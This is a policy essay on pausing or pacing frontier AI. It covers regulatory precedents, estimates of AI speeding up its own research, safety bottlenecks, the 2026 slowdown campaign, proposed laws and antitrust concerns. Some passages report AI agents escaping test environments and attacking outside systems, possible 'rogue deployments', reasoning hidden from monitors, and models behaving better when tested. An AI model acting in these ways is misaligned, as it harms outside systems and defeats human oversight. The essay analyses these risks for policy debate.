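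Johnson and colleagues had no control group, because the GDPR also affected websites outside Europe. They trust the one-week figures most, since little else could have changed so quickly. The later recovery is harder to interpret. Vendor use had been growing by about 6% a year, so even after returning to its old level, it could still have been lower than it would have been without the GDPR. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have gone back to using more vendors because nobody was punished. The researchers did not measure prices, so higher concentration doesn't prove that websites paid more.

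Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) report a much larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, which suggests that developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed. Using an economic model, they estimate that consumers lose 32% of the value they get from apps in the long run, before counting any benefit from better privacy.

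The disappearance of existing apps may have had another cause. Kollnig and Binns (2022) point out in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* that Google was removing old and low-quality apps from its store at the time. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day about two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law, much as it had before.

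The fall in new apps is more convincing, because it also happened on Apple's store, where Google's clean-up can't explain it. But the app market might have been slowing for other reasons, and Janßen and colleagues had no comparison group of apps that the law clearly didn't affect. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The survey confirms that the law had some effect, but not that it halved the number of new apps.

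*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (Miller, Skiera and Schmitt, 2024) used visits by people outside the EU to websites outside the EU as a comparison group. Across 6,387 websites, the GDPR had reduced weekly visits by 5% after three months and 10% after eighteen, so a study of only the first few months could have missed half the effect. The smallest tenth of sites lost 21.5% of their visits and the largest tenth lost 9.0%, which means the largest sites' traffic rose by about 16% relative to the smallest. About a quarter of all sites gained visits.

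A later study, *Does privacy regulation harm content providers?* (Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues, 2026), found much less harm when it compared European and American news and media websites. The European sites cut back more on tracking and had fewer page views per user, but they survived at similar rates, and the study found no sign that they published less or that quality fell. News sites may have coped better than new apps because they already had loyal readers.

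In *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation*, Yun (2024) reviewed 31 studies and concluded that the law modestly improved privacy, reduced startup activity and innovation, and imposed disproportionate costs on smaller firms. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that a strict, uniform rule will favour large companies, at least for a while. The size of the effect varies widely by industry and depends on enforcement.

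### The cost of getting a drug approved

Drug regulation is a closer parallel to requiring regulators' approval for each frontier model before release. In 1962 the United States began to require proof that new drugs worked, in addition to proof that they were safe. The economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) that the change drastically reduced research productivity at small drug companies. Large companies suffered much less, and they gained sales because they faced less competition.

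Clinical trials are a large fixed cost that is hardest for small companies to afford, so many now develop a promising drug and then sell it, or the whole company, to a large one that can pay for the final trials. Small companies keep inventing, but the large ones still control which drugs reach patients and at what price. If safety approval for AI became too expensive, small developers might similarly sell their best ideas to the frontier companies.

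### What carries over to AI

Like nuclear power and medicines, AI has high fixed costs. If safety assessments are expensive and the rules keep changing, small developers will probably leave first. A regulator could limit the damage by finalizing the requirements for each model before its training starts, so that companies wouldn't have to repeat assessments halfway through.

A pause on frontier training would also be easier to enforce than one on gene splicing, because frontier training needs scarce chips in large data centres, while gene splicing needs only a modest laboratory. The scarcity of chips also makes it more likely that large companies would become entrenched than it was in web advertising, where a site that dropped a small vendor in 2018 could hire it again a few months later. An AI company that gave up its chips might not get them back.

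AI is advancing much faster than any of these technologies did. A seven-month pause made little difference to recombinant DNA research, but an AI company that paused alone for that long could lose its lead. Overruns would also matter more. Gan assumes that compute grows fourfold a year. At that rate, it would grow about 80-fold during a one-year pause that overran to 38 months, like the one on gain-of-function research.

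The commercial stakes are also far higher for AI. In 1974 there was no recombinant DNA industry to lobby against a moratorium, and the gain-of-function pause affected a few research projects that relied on public grants. Frontier AI companies rely on private investors and have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. To slow them, a government would have to restrict their chips, training or sales rather than withhold research grants, and the companies could afford to fight these restrictions in court and in elections.

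Restraint is even harder when a technology has military value. Europe could refuse GM crops for decades without worrying that rivals who grew them would threaten its security. Even the gain-of-function pause allowed exceptions for national security. The 1958 nuclear test moratorium is a closer match for AI in this respect, and it lasted less than three years.

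## What extra time would buy for safety

Supporters of a slowdown argue that AI's abilities are growing faster than developers' means of controlling them. They say better safeguards take time to develop, however much money a company spends, and a slowdown would provide that time. Even a halt as short as the nuclear test moratorium could be worthwhile if people used it to make AI much safer.

AI can speed up safety research too, but it can't shorten the time needed to watch how models behave in real use. Suppose that at the old speed of progress, models would become dangerous in 24 months, and making them safe would take 12 months of research and 6 months of watching them in use.

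| How much AI speeds up all research | Months until models are dangerous | Months that safety work needs | Months to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 2 times | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 times | 8 | 10 | −2 |
| 4 times | 6 | 9 | −3 |

AI helps both kinds of research equally here, but safety work still falls behind because nothing shortens the six months of observation. A mild slowdown would fix this. In the third row, the developer would only have to slow its capability research from 3 times the old speed to 2.4 times, provided that safety research continued at full speed.

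### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

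The figure of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the test scores, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump followed by ordinary progress, but he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that, to avoid helping competitors, the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public cannot check the strongest part of the case.

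Anthropic's own measurements suggest the same. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June, reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but added that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In August, a public report from Anthropic described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

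Doubling the speed of progress takes far more than doubling what each researcher gets done, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. A model's ability depends on compute and on better methods. If each normally supplies half of the progress, and compute grows no faster than before, then methods have to improve three times as fast:

½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery without more compute takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, gives a range of four to nine times. She raises it to roughly ten because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12. The two figures are surprisingly close, but Cotra's depends on the weights assumed for labour and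 compute, and the staff may misjudge how much faster they are.

Within a week, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's findings that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless the world deliberately slows down. Their simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and their main model, once fitted to the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027.

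METR's assessment influenced this forecast more than any other evidence, so the two are not independent signs of acceleration. Lifland and colleagues also published in a hurry and warned of possible errors. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people are treating a real possibility as the default expectation.

### Whether safeguards are keeping up

During 2026, AI agents at several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, left their test environments and attacked outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei wrote in September that in 6 to 12 months, agents with the same faults but greater abilities might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incidents show that safeguards can fail at today's level of ability. They are weaker evidence that safeguards are falling further behind AI abilities, because companies that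 run many more agents will see more failures even if each agent is as safe as before.

Outside reviews suggest that the margin of safety has become thinner. Anthropic argued in February that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but METR (2026) did not think the company's report adequately supported that conclusion. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerned the models of mid-July, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. METR had also studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human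 knowledge.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in tests of public models that it is also getting harder to tell how capable a model is. A rule that takes effect at a certain level of ability will be hard to apply if tests can't show when a model has reached that level.

The clearest sign that a safeguard is weakening comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Developers catch some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes down before it answers, which works only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

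Lindsey's team at Anthropic is trying to replace what it is losing. It can now translate some of a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team has had less success with its original aim of explaining all of a model's mechanisms, and over the past year it has moved towards work that could help within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team made a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier.

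Some safety work has gone faster than planned. In February Anthropic set a goal of building a system that could find ways round the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It was only moderately confident of meeting its deadline of 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the system was finished on 6 October.

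That goal was unusually well suited to automation because an attempt to get around a safeguard either works or doesn't. An explanation of why a model misbehaved is much harder to score. METR measured Anthropic's acceleration on well-defined tasks, so AI is probably speeding up safety research that depends on such explanations less than it speeds up capability research. If AI doubled the speed of capability research and left safety research unchanged, the developer in the opening example would have 12 months to do 18 months of safety work.

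### What safety researchers are short of

A slowdown would give researchers more time, but some safety work is limited by other things. The table gives a rough judgment of what limits several kinds of safety work.

| Problem | What seems to be missing | Would a slowdown help? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out why an agent misbehaved | Skilled people and time | Yes, because they would have fewer new models to investigate |
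| Monitoring reasoning that a model doesn't write down | Time and access to the newest models | Yes, if the researchers can study those models |
| Explaining everything a model does | A workable method | Perhaps, but only over many years |
| Testing safety ideas on large models | Compute | Only if companies give safety teams the compute they save |
| Checking companies' claims from outside | Access, and permission to publish | Not by itself |

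The shortage of people is clearest in the interpretability teams. Lindsey mentions a growing need to investigate incidents, and each researcher who does this has less time for long-term questions. With fewer urgent investigations, some could return to trying to understand models fully. But the team also changed direction because that had proved difficult, so an extra year might not be enough to succeed.

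Companies could give outside evaluators more access immediately, without slowing down. Even during its 11-week assessment, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators with employee-level access would help at any pace of development, though its value would also depend on whether they could publish their findings.

A slowdown might or might not give safety researchers more compute. If a company stopped a large training run and gave the chips to its safety team, the team could run more experiments, but if the company used the chips to serve more customers, safety researchers would gain only the extra months. Lifland and colleagues' earlier proposal therefore reserved a share of compute for safety as well as limiting the share for stronger models.

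### Was 2023 too early?

Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Amodei once considered AI progress too powerful to halt, and wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He still opposes stopping, but he now wants to slow progress down.

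Some supporters of a pause reply that theoretical work never needed frontier models. A mathematician trying to define what it means for an AI to accept correction can work without a large model, and the field has put little effort into such questions. For her, a month's delay in 2023 would have been as useful as one now, because either would give her one more month before the answer is needed. An experimenter, by contrast, gains more from a month with a model that can deceive people than from a month with one that can't.

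Both points can be true, and the best timing for a pause depends on how much delay is politically possible. If governments will tolerate only one pause, it makes sense to save it for when researchers can learn the most from experiments, but if they would tolerate several, an early one needn't have been wasted. One weakness of the theoretical argument is that theorists were free to work from 2023 to 2026 without a pause. Few people tried, so nobody knows how much they would have achieved with another six months.

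People also disagree about how much delay would be enough now. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and that this would require an international agreement because the American lead over China is much shorter.

Amodei and Lifland may be further apart on the goal than on the speed of research. Suppose today's risk is 20% and safety work halves it each year:

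| Target risk | Years of safety work |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2 |
| 1% | 4.3 |
| 0.1% | 7.6 |

A two-year delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5%. Anyone who wants the risk to be very small would need to wait much longer or show that safety work can go faster than assumed here.

Amodei objects to treating the risk as a fixed probability. He thinks it depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they understand its inner workings and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. That is a good reason not to trust any single estimate much. But it also makes his optimism depend partly on interpretability, and his own company's researchers say developers can't yet rely mainly on their interpretability tools.

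The dispute is sharper over what Anthropic has promised, which is a 14-day wait. Häggström (2026) ridicules it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks slowing only to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. If dangerous AI were six model generations away, as he supposes for the sake of argument, six such waits would add 84 days. Two weeks is long enough to test a finished model but too short to solve most safety problems that need new research. Amodei describes the wait as a small first step.

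### Pausing or pacing

Another objection to a full pause, whenever it happens, is that it would leave safety researchers without new models to study. New models can fail in new ways, so researchers may need to study each generation as it appears. Before Anthropic trained Mythos 5.2, for example, nobody could have measured how well it reasons without writing its steps down. During a long pause, researchers would become experts on ageing models and might face a backlog of unfamiliar problems when training resumed. Pacing would give them new models and more time to study each one.

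The objection gets stronger as the pause gets longer. If today's models offer almost endless material for research, as Amodei says in arguing for a slowdown, researchers would have plenty to do during a pause of a year or two, which undermines this objection to stopping. Governments could also end a pause in steps, allowing one modest increase in ability, stopping again until researchers understood the result, and then allowing another.

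In practice, a slowdown and a series of pauses can have similar effects. If the progress of 2025 had taken five to ten years instead of one, researchers would have spent years with each generation of models, much as they would under a series of pauses. The policies may differ more in enforcement. Inspectors can more easily check whether a large training run is taking place than whether AI is improving at an agreed speed, particularly now that abilities are harder to measure.

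The choice between a pause and a speed limit also depends on how soon people think AI could take over. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who wants a pause, thinks it could happen within 6 to 12 months at the present rate. Someone who believes this has little reason to spend months designing a finely tuned speed limit, but people who expect several more years have time to design one and would lose more of AI's benefits by stopping at once.

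### Time for security, law and public debate

Extra time would allow for better security as well as more safety research. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company soon trained an AI able to replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A theft would also destroy the lead that makes a slowdown feasible. Better security takes years of work on buildings, hardware, software and staff vetting, and most of that work doesn't depend on having a stronger model. Hospitals and utilities would also have longer to fix weaknesses in their software before criminals got more capable hacking tools.

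Legislatures would also have more time to act, although perhaps not enough. If AI able to replace the best AI researchers is nine months away, as one of the AI Futures Project's extrapolations implies, halving the speed of progress would put it 18 months away. By comparison, the American review of gain-of-function research took 38 months. A government would have to legislate unusually quickly, or use the first few months to pass a simple rule that gave it more time.

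Amodei argues that society must have a say in how people use AI and that public deliberation takes time. That deliberation would be more useful if the public could see the evidence. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should read METR's full assessment. Legislators could do both without a slowdown, and doing so would help them decide whether one is needed.

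### How to tell whether waiting had worked

If a slowdown ended without a catastrophe, that would be little evidence that it had worked, because there might not have been one anyway. No one could measure the fall in risk directly either. For people now alive, a one-year wait would have to cut the risk by about 0.6 percentage points to do as much good as harm, and experts' estimates of the risk differ by far more than that. Evaluators would have to judge the slowdown by things they can measure, preferably ones that they and the companies had agreed on before it began.

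One useful test would be to plant hidden faults in models. Suppose outside evaluators trained such faults into 20 models, mixed them with 20 sound ones, and asked a company's safety team to find the faulty ones. If the team found 8 before the slowdown and 18 a year later, without raising more false alarms, its methods would have improved. Evaluators should then repeat the test on a newer model, since a method that works on one generation may fail on the next. Researchers could also write down predictions of how a new model will behave before it is trained. If their predictions became more accurate, that would suggest they understood the training process better.

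Counting incidents gives only limited evidence of safety. If inspectors check 1,000 runs of an AI agent and find no serious misbehaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a company that ran the agent a million times a day would have about 3,000 serious incidents daily. The rate could be higher still if models behave better when they detect a test.

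Anthropic's goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards is a useful model in some respects, because the company set the date and the standard in advance. But the company judged its own success, and the goal covered misuse by people rather than loss of control. Similar goals for monitoring and alignment, judged by outsiders, would show whether the extra time was producing results. If results had barely improved after a year, lack of time was probably not the main obstacle, and governments would have to change the research effort or accept a much longer delay.

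Opponents of a pause often ask how anyone would know when to end it. Companies that keep going have the same problem, because they need the same kinds of test to know whether their next model is safe enough to build.

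## The 2026 campaign to slow down and the antitrust case against it

By the summer of 2026, many of the people calling for a slowdown were building frontier models. US competition law punishes rivals who jointly hold back their products, so they could not just agree to go slower and asked the government for help. President Trump rejected the idea, some of their competitors opposed it, and four paying customers sued.

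### The petition and the first essay

*Pacing the Frontier*, the petition of 28 July, asked only that the US government support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by the company SmarterX. The signers were worried about AI systems that do AI research. OpenAI had an internal target of having such systems do a significant share of its research by 2028. The signers did not propose a speed limit or ask anyone to slow down yet.

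The petition had 1,324 signatures, according to the programmer Willison (2026). The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios.

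A company gives up very little by asking for tools. Amodei went further on 12 September, in the first of his two essays on pacing. He had become convinced that AI was speeding up its own development, and the OpenAI agents that had attacked outside systems alarmed him.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, evaluators embedded in each frontier company would check that it kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

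The first step was the only one Anthropic could take alone, and it immediately committed to taking it. That step might make the others easier, because a company has less reason to race if it trusts that someone will notice when its rivals cheat.

### How companies and governments responded

Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed Amodei within hours (Parekh 2026, *AI*). They endorsed the goal of slowing down but no particular pace. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman was still presenting his staff with three pacing proposals in October, and predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every frontier developer to accept one.

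Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei. So did Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, although his chief scientist had signed the petition. Both had commercial reasons to object, since Nvidia sells the chips that a slowdown might leave idle and Meta was trying to catch up.

Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Trump asked why the industry's leaders wanted rules that "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". On 19 September he said he would form an AI task force and appoint an "AI czar", but gave few details.

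Ten days later the White House produced a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence with four commitments. Amodei was pleased that it favoured steps like embedded evaluators across the industry. The accord was a notable change of tone for an administration that had dismissed the campaign two weeks earlier, but it had no penalty for breaking the commitments, so a company that expected to gain from racing could sign it and keep racing.

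China's part was also modest. Around a state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't slow AI development in either country. Amodei wants to keep denying China advanced chips while seeking its cooperation. The chip controls give the United States more time, but they also give Chinese leaders a reason to suspect that the real purpose of a joint slowdown is to keep China behind.

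### Two plans for a law

On 30 November, in his second essay, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or started using one in-house, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. The last two principles would limit speed directly, by making companies wait before they used a new model to improve its successors and by blocking models whose safety had not kept pace with their abilities.

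Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a much stricter bill on 3 September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

| | Amodei's principles | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger models | Allowed unless the government finds an unacceptable risk | Paused until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process |
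| Superintelligence | No ban, but a speed limit on AI that improves AI | Permanent ban |
| Who must obey | Companies at or near the frontier | Everyone, in the case of the ban |
| Other countries | Chip controls, and talks with China | The US would seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere |

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence surprisingly broadly. Its definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The Future of Life Institute's version required AI to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Today's best models already match most people at many tasks, so a court might find that the bill banned products already on sale. Far fewer models would qualify if "human performance"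 meant the performance of the best experts. A second part of the definition covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to what the sponsors fear but very hard to test safely.

Amodei's waiting period has a similar difficulty. It would last 60 to 90 days at first and apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities". If that meant 10% better on some scale, a company could release two models in a row, each 9% better than the last, and gain 19% without waiting. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through the wait.

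Either plan would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress to override his veto. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, has called AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the administration to veto anything that passes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate on safety.

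### OpenAI's proposed stopping point

A speed limit needs some way to measure progress, and on 22 November Pachocki proposed one. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text. Developers usually report its logarithm, averaged over the text:

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, before later training stages such as reinforcement learning. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. At about 0.76, or 2.1 tokens, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki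 expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

He wants developers to agree on a series of "common limits" and to cross each one only after researchers reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as finding a method to replace reading a model's written reasoning.

But the figures are not comparable between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens. If two models predict a text equally well, each with a total loss of 700, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their average losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. The second model would seem much closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve that problem. The companies also test on different private code, which an outside evaluator could fix by testing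 every model on the same secret text.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a deeper objection on 4 December. If a rule limited only the first stage of training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but because of later training they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

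Kaplan has a commercial interest here, because a crude limit on loss per token would restrict his company first. But he is right that loss per token misses part of what makes a model capable. Pachocki himself had suggested combining perplexity with other measurements.

### What had slowed by December

OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed training, but their releases show little sign of a slowdown before December. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, Fable 5.1 about 84 days later, and Fable 5.2 within another 90 days. OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced his bill. Chinese developers also kept releasing models in November.

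The clearer changes were inside the companies. In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that this had come "at a real competitive cost". Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. OpenAI was responding to particular failures both times, and would have had good reason to stop even without a campaign for a slowdown.

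Amodei said that no security incident had prompted Anthropic's November delay and that he would extend it if necessary. Anthropic put off training by at least six weeks, adopted the 14-day wait, and stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to alignment, security and safeguards, and was now moving over 100 more, including several of its most senior capability leads. Amodei called these steps experiments and did not promise to make them permanent.

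Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such measures would delay dangerous AI. His figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days before dangerous abilities arrive |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
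| A 60–90 day wait for every new model | 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

The six-week delay achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep finding better methods and improving the models they already have, then use what they learned when training starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the resulting delay, but even doubling the figure would give less than a week.

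The estimated effect of waiting periods is smaller than the sum of the waits would suggest, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime and lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them. Lifland also generously assumed that the wait would cover every small improvement. The effect would be smaller if companies applied it only to major models.

Six weeks could matter far more to Anthropic's business. Amodei said the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay was "very substantial". He and Lifland can both be right, because the delay could lose the company customers to a rival while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives.

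### The charge of self-interest

Critics suspect the leading companies want a slowdown because it would be good for business. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's plan to drug companies designing approval rules so onerous that cheap generics never reach the market.

A frontier company could gain from supporting a slowdown. It could help write a milder law than the one Sanders wants, and it could slow its rivals, especially if it already had the best model. It could also spend less on research while customers kept paying for existing products, which would help it recover its enormous costs. A reputation for caution might also attract investors.

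The charge about rivals has the most substance. Open-weight models would find the same safety test harder to pass, because nobody can recall them once people have copied them. Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to chips and data centres and to crack down on distillation. These measures would slow the trailing competitors that hold down Anthropic's prices. Anthropic replied in the summer that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", but a test can keep competitors out without being a ban.

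His proposals would exempt companies far from the frontier, including most startups. The proposals would affect only the leaders and the few followers close behind, and those followers matter most for competition.

The evidence for the other motives is weaker. Amodei argues that a federal law should set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. If he mainly wanted a mild law, he would probably ask Congress to override stricter state laws, as many companies want. Mowshowitz also quotes him as saying that obeying the new rules should not protect companies from being sued for harm, which would expose Anthropic to more legal risk. But he prefers his own plan to a pause, so he may still hope to prevent something stricter.

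The share-listing motive could explain the September essay, which came two months before Anthropic went public. It explains the training delay less well, because Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading. However, the shares had dipped below their $83 listing price the week before the announcement, and Parekh reports that they rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news.

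That rise is hard to interpret. Investors might have expected a law that would hold back Anthropic's rivals, thought a more careful company was less likely to cause an expensive disaster, or reacted to something else that morning. The rise does suggest that they did not expect the delay to cost Anthropic much. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions another possible motive for the delay. Anthropic was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies.

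The companies have also done things that are hard to explain as a plan to protect their lead. OpenAI published years of perplexity figures, although Pachocki admitted that they show competitors where it stands. Anthropic acted without waiting for its rivals. More than 1,300 employees supported the petition. Many of them own shares, but it seems unlikely that so many would endorse a story about the dangers of their own work just to raise the share price. Outsiders such as Lifland and Häggström complain that Anthropic is slowing down too little.

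Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to serve its mission. Mowshowitz thinks its record is mixed. Amodei's idea of a "race to the top" is that a leading company shows careful practices are possible, and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it. Mowshowitz likes this tactic but objects to the broader idea because Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes other companies to race too. He notes that a company can set an example without being in the lead.

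Overall, the evidence fits a company that is sincerely worried about AI and also prefers the remedies that cost it least. Better evidence would come from choices in which safety and profit point in different directions:

| Evidence | If safety matters most | If market advantage matters most |
|---|---|---|
| A proposed limit that lets followers catch up with the leader | The leader supports it | The leader resists it |
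| Public funding for followers' safety tests | The leader supports it | The leader lobbies against it |
| Evaluators find something embarrassing | The company lets them publish it | The company removes it |
| Private emails about a delay | Staff discuss risks they hope to reduce | Staff discuss rivals, prices and share sales |

None of these would be conclusive. For example, Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence on its acceleration, but it had a plausible commercial reason. The private emails would probably be the most revealing, and a lawsuit could force the companies to hand them over.

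### Why rivals may not agree to go slower

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds are illegal per se, meaning that companies cannot defend them by showing they had a good reason. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, explains that agreements to limit output are in this category and that a pause could look like one.

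An agreement to innovate more slowly can hurt customers in the same way as a price rise, because they pay the same for a worse product than they would have had. In 1969 the US Department of Justice sued the large car makers for conspiring to delay developing equipment to reduce air pollution. The car makers settled by promising not to restrain one another's research.

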